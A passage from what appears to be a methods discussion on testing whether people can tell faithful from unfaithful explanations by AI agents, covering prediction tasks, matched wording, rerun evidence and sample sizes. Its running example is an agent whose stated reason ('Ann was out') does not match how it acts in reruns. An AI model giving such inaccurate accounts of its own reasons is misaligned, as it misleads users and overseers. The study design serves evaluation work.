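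Only 35% of people approve of the wrong action after a faithful explanation, and this low rate is a success. A user who reads "It was first on the list" learns that the agent chose the shop for a poor reason and ignored the request for the cheapest coffee.

### Checking what people learned

The study should also ask participants to predict what the agent will do next, which can reveal that an explanation is misleading even when everyone who read it felt they understood the agent. Suppose participants read that the agent used the kitchen because Ann was out, and then estimate how likely it is to go there when she is in. Someone who believes the explanation might say 20%. If the agent still goes there in 90% of reruns with Ann in, that estimate is wrong by 70 percentage points. Someone who saw no explanation and guessed 50% would be wrong by only 40.

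Researchers should compare people's predictions with how often the agent acts a given way over many runs, because a single run could make a good estimate look wrong. They should also choose new situations that the explanation doesn't already describe, so that people can't answer correctly by repeating what they just read.

The faithful and unfaithful explanations should be similar in length, tone and level of detail. If the faithful ones are longer or more cautious, the study may measure only how people react to style. Researchers could check this by asking a separate group to rate how plausible each explanation sounds, without saying which ones are faithful.

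The proportion of wrong actions also matters, because participants may become more suspicious of an agent that is wrong half the time than of one that is usually right. One solution is to show each person a realistic mixture with only a few mistakes, and recruit enough people to get useful results for those mistakes. Another is to show each person one case, as Park and colleagues did. Measuring people's general trust in technology beforehand would also help, because in Winikoff's study it correlated moderately with trust in the pancake robot and somewhat less with trust in the drone.

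The same design can test whether evidence helps people judge an explanation. One group could read only "I went to the kitchen because Ann was out", while another also reads that the agent went there in 45 of 50 reruns with Ann in. The reruns give the second group reason to doubt the explanation. If that group accepts it as often as the first, the researchers need a clearer way to present the reruns.

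Such studies need larger groups than Winikoff's. If 35 people judge a faithful explanation and 35 others judge an unfaithful one, and the results are 80% and 70%, the 95% interval for the difference is about −10 to 30 percentage points. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, assuming one judgment per person. They could instead ask each person for several judgments, but they would have to allow for the similarity between one person's answers.
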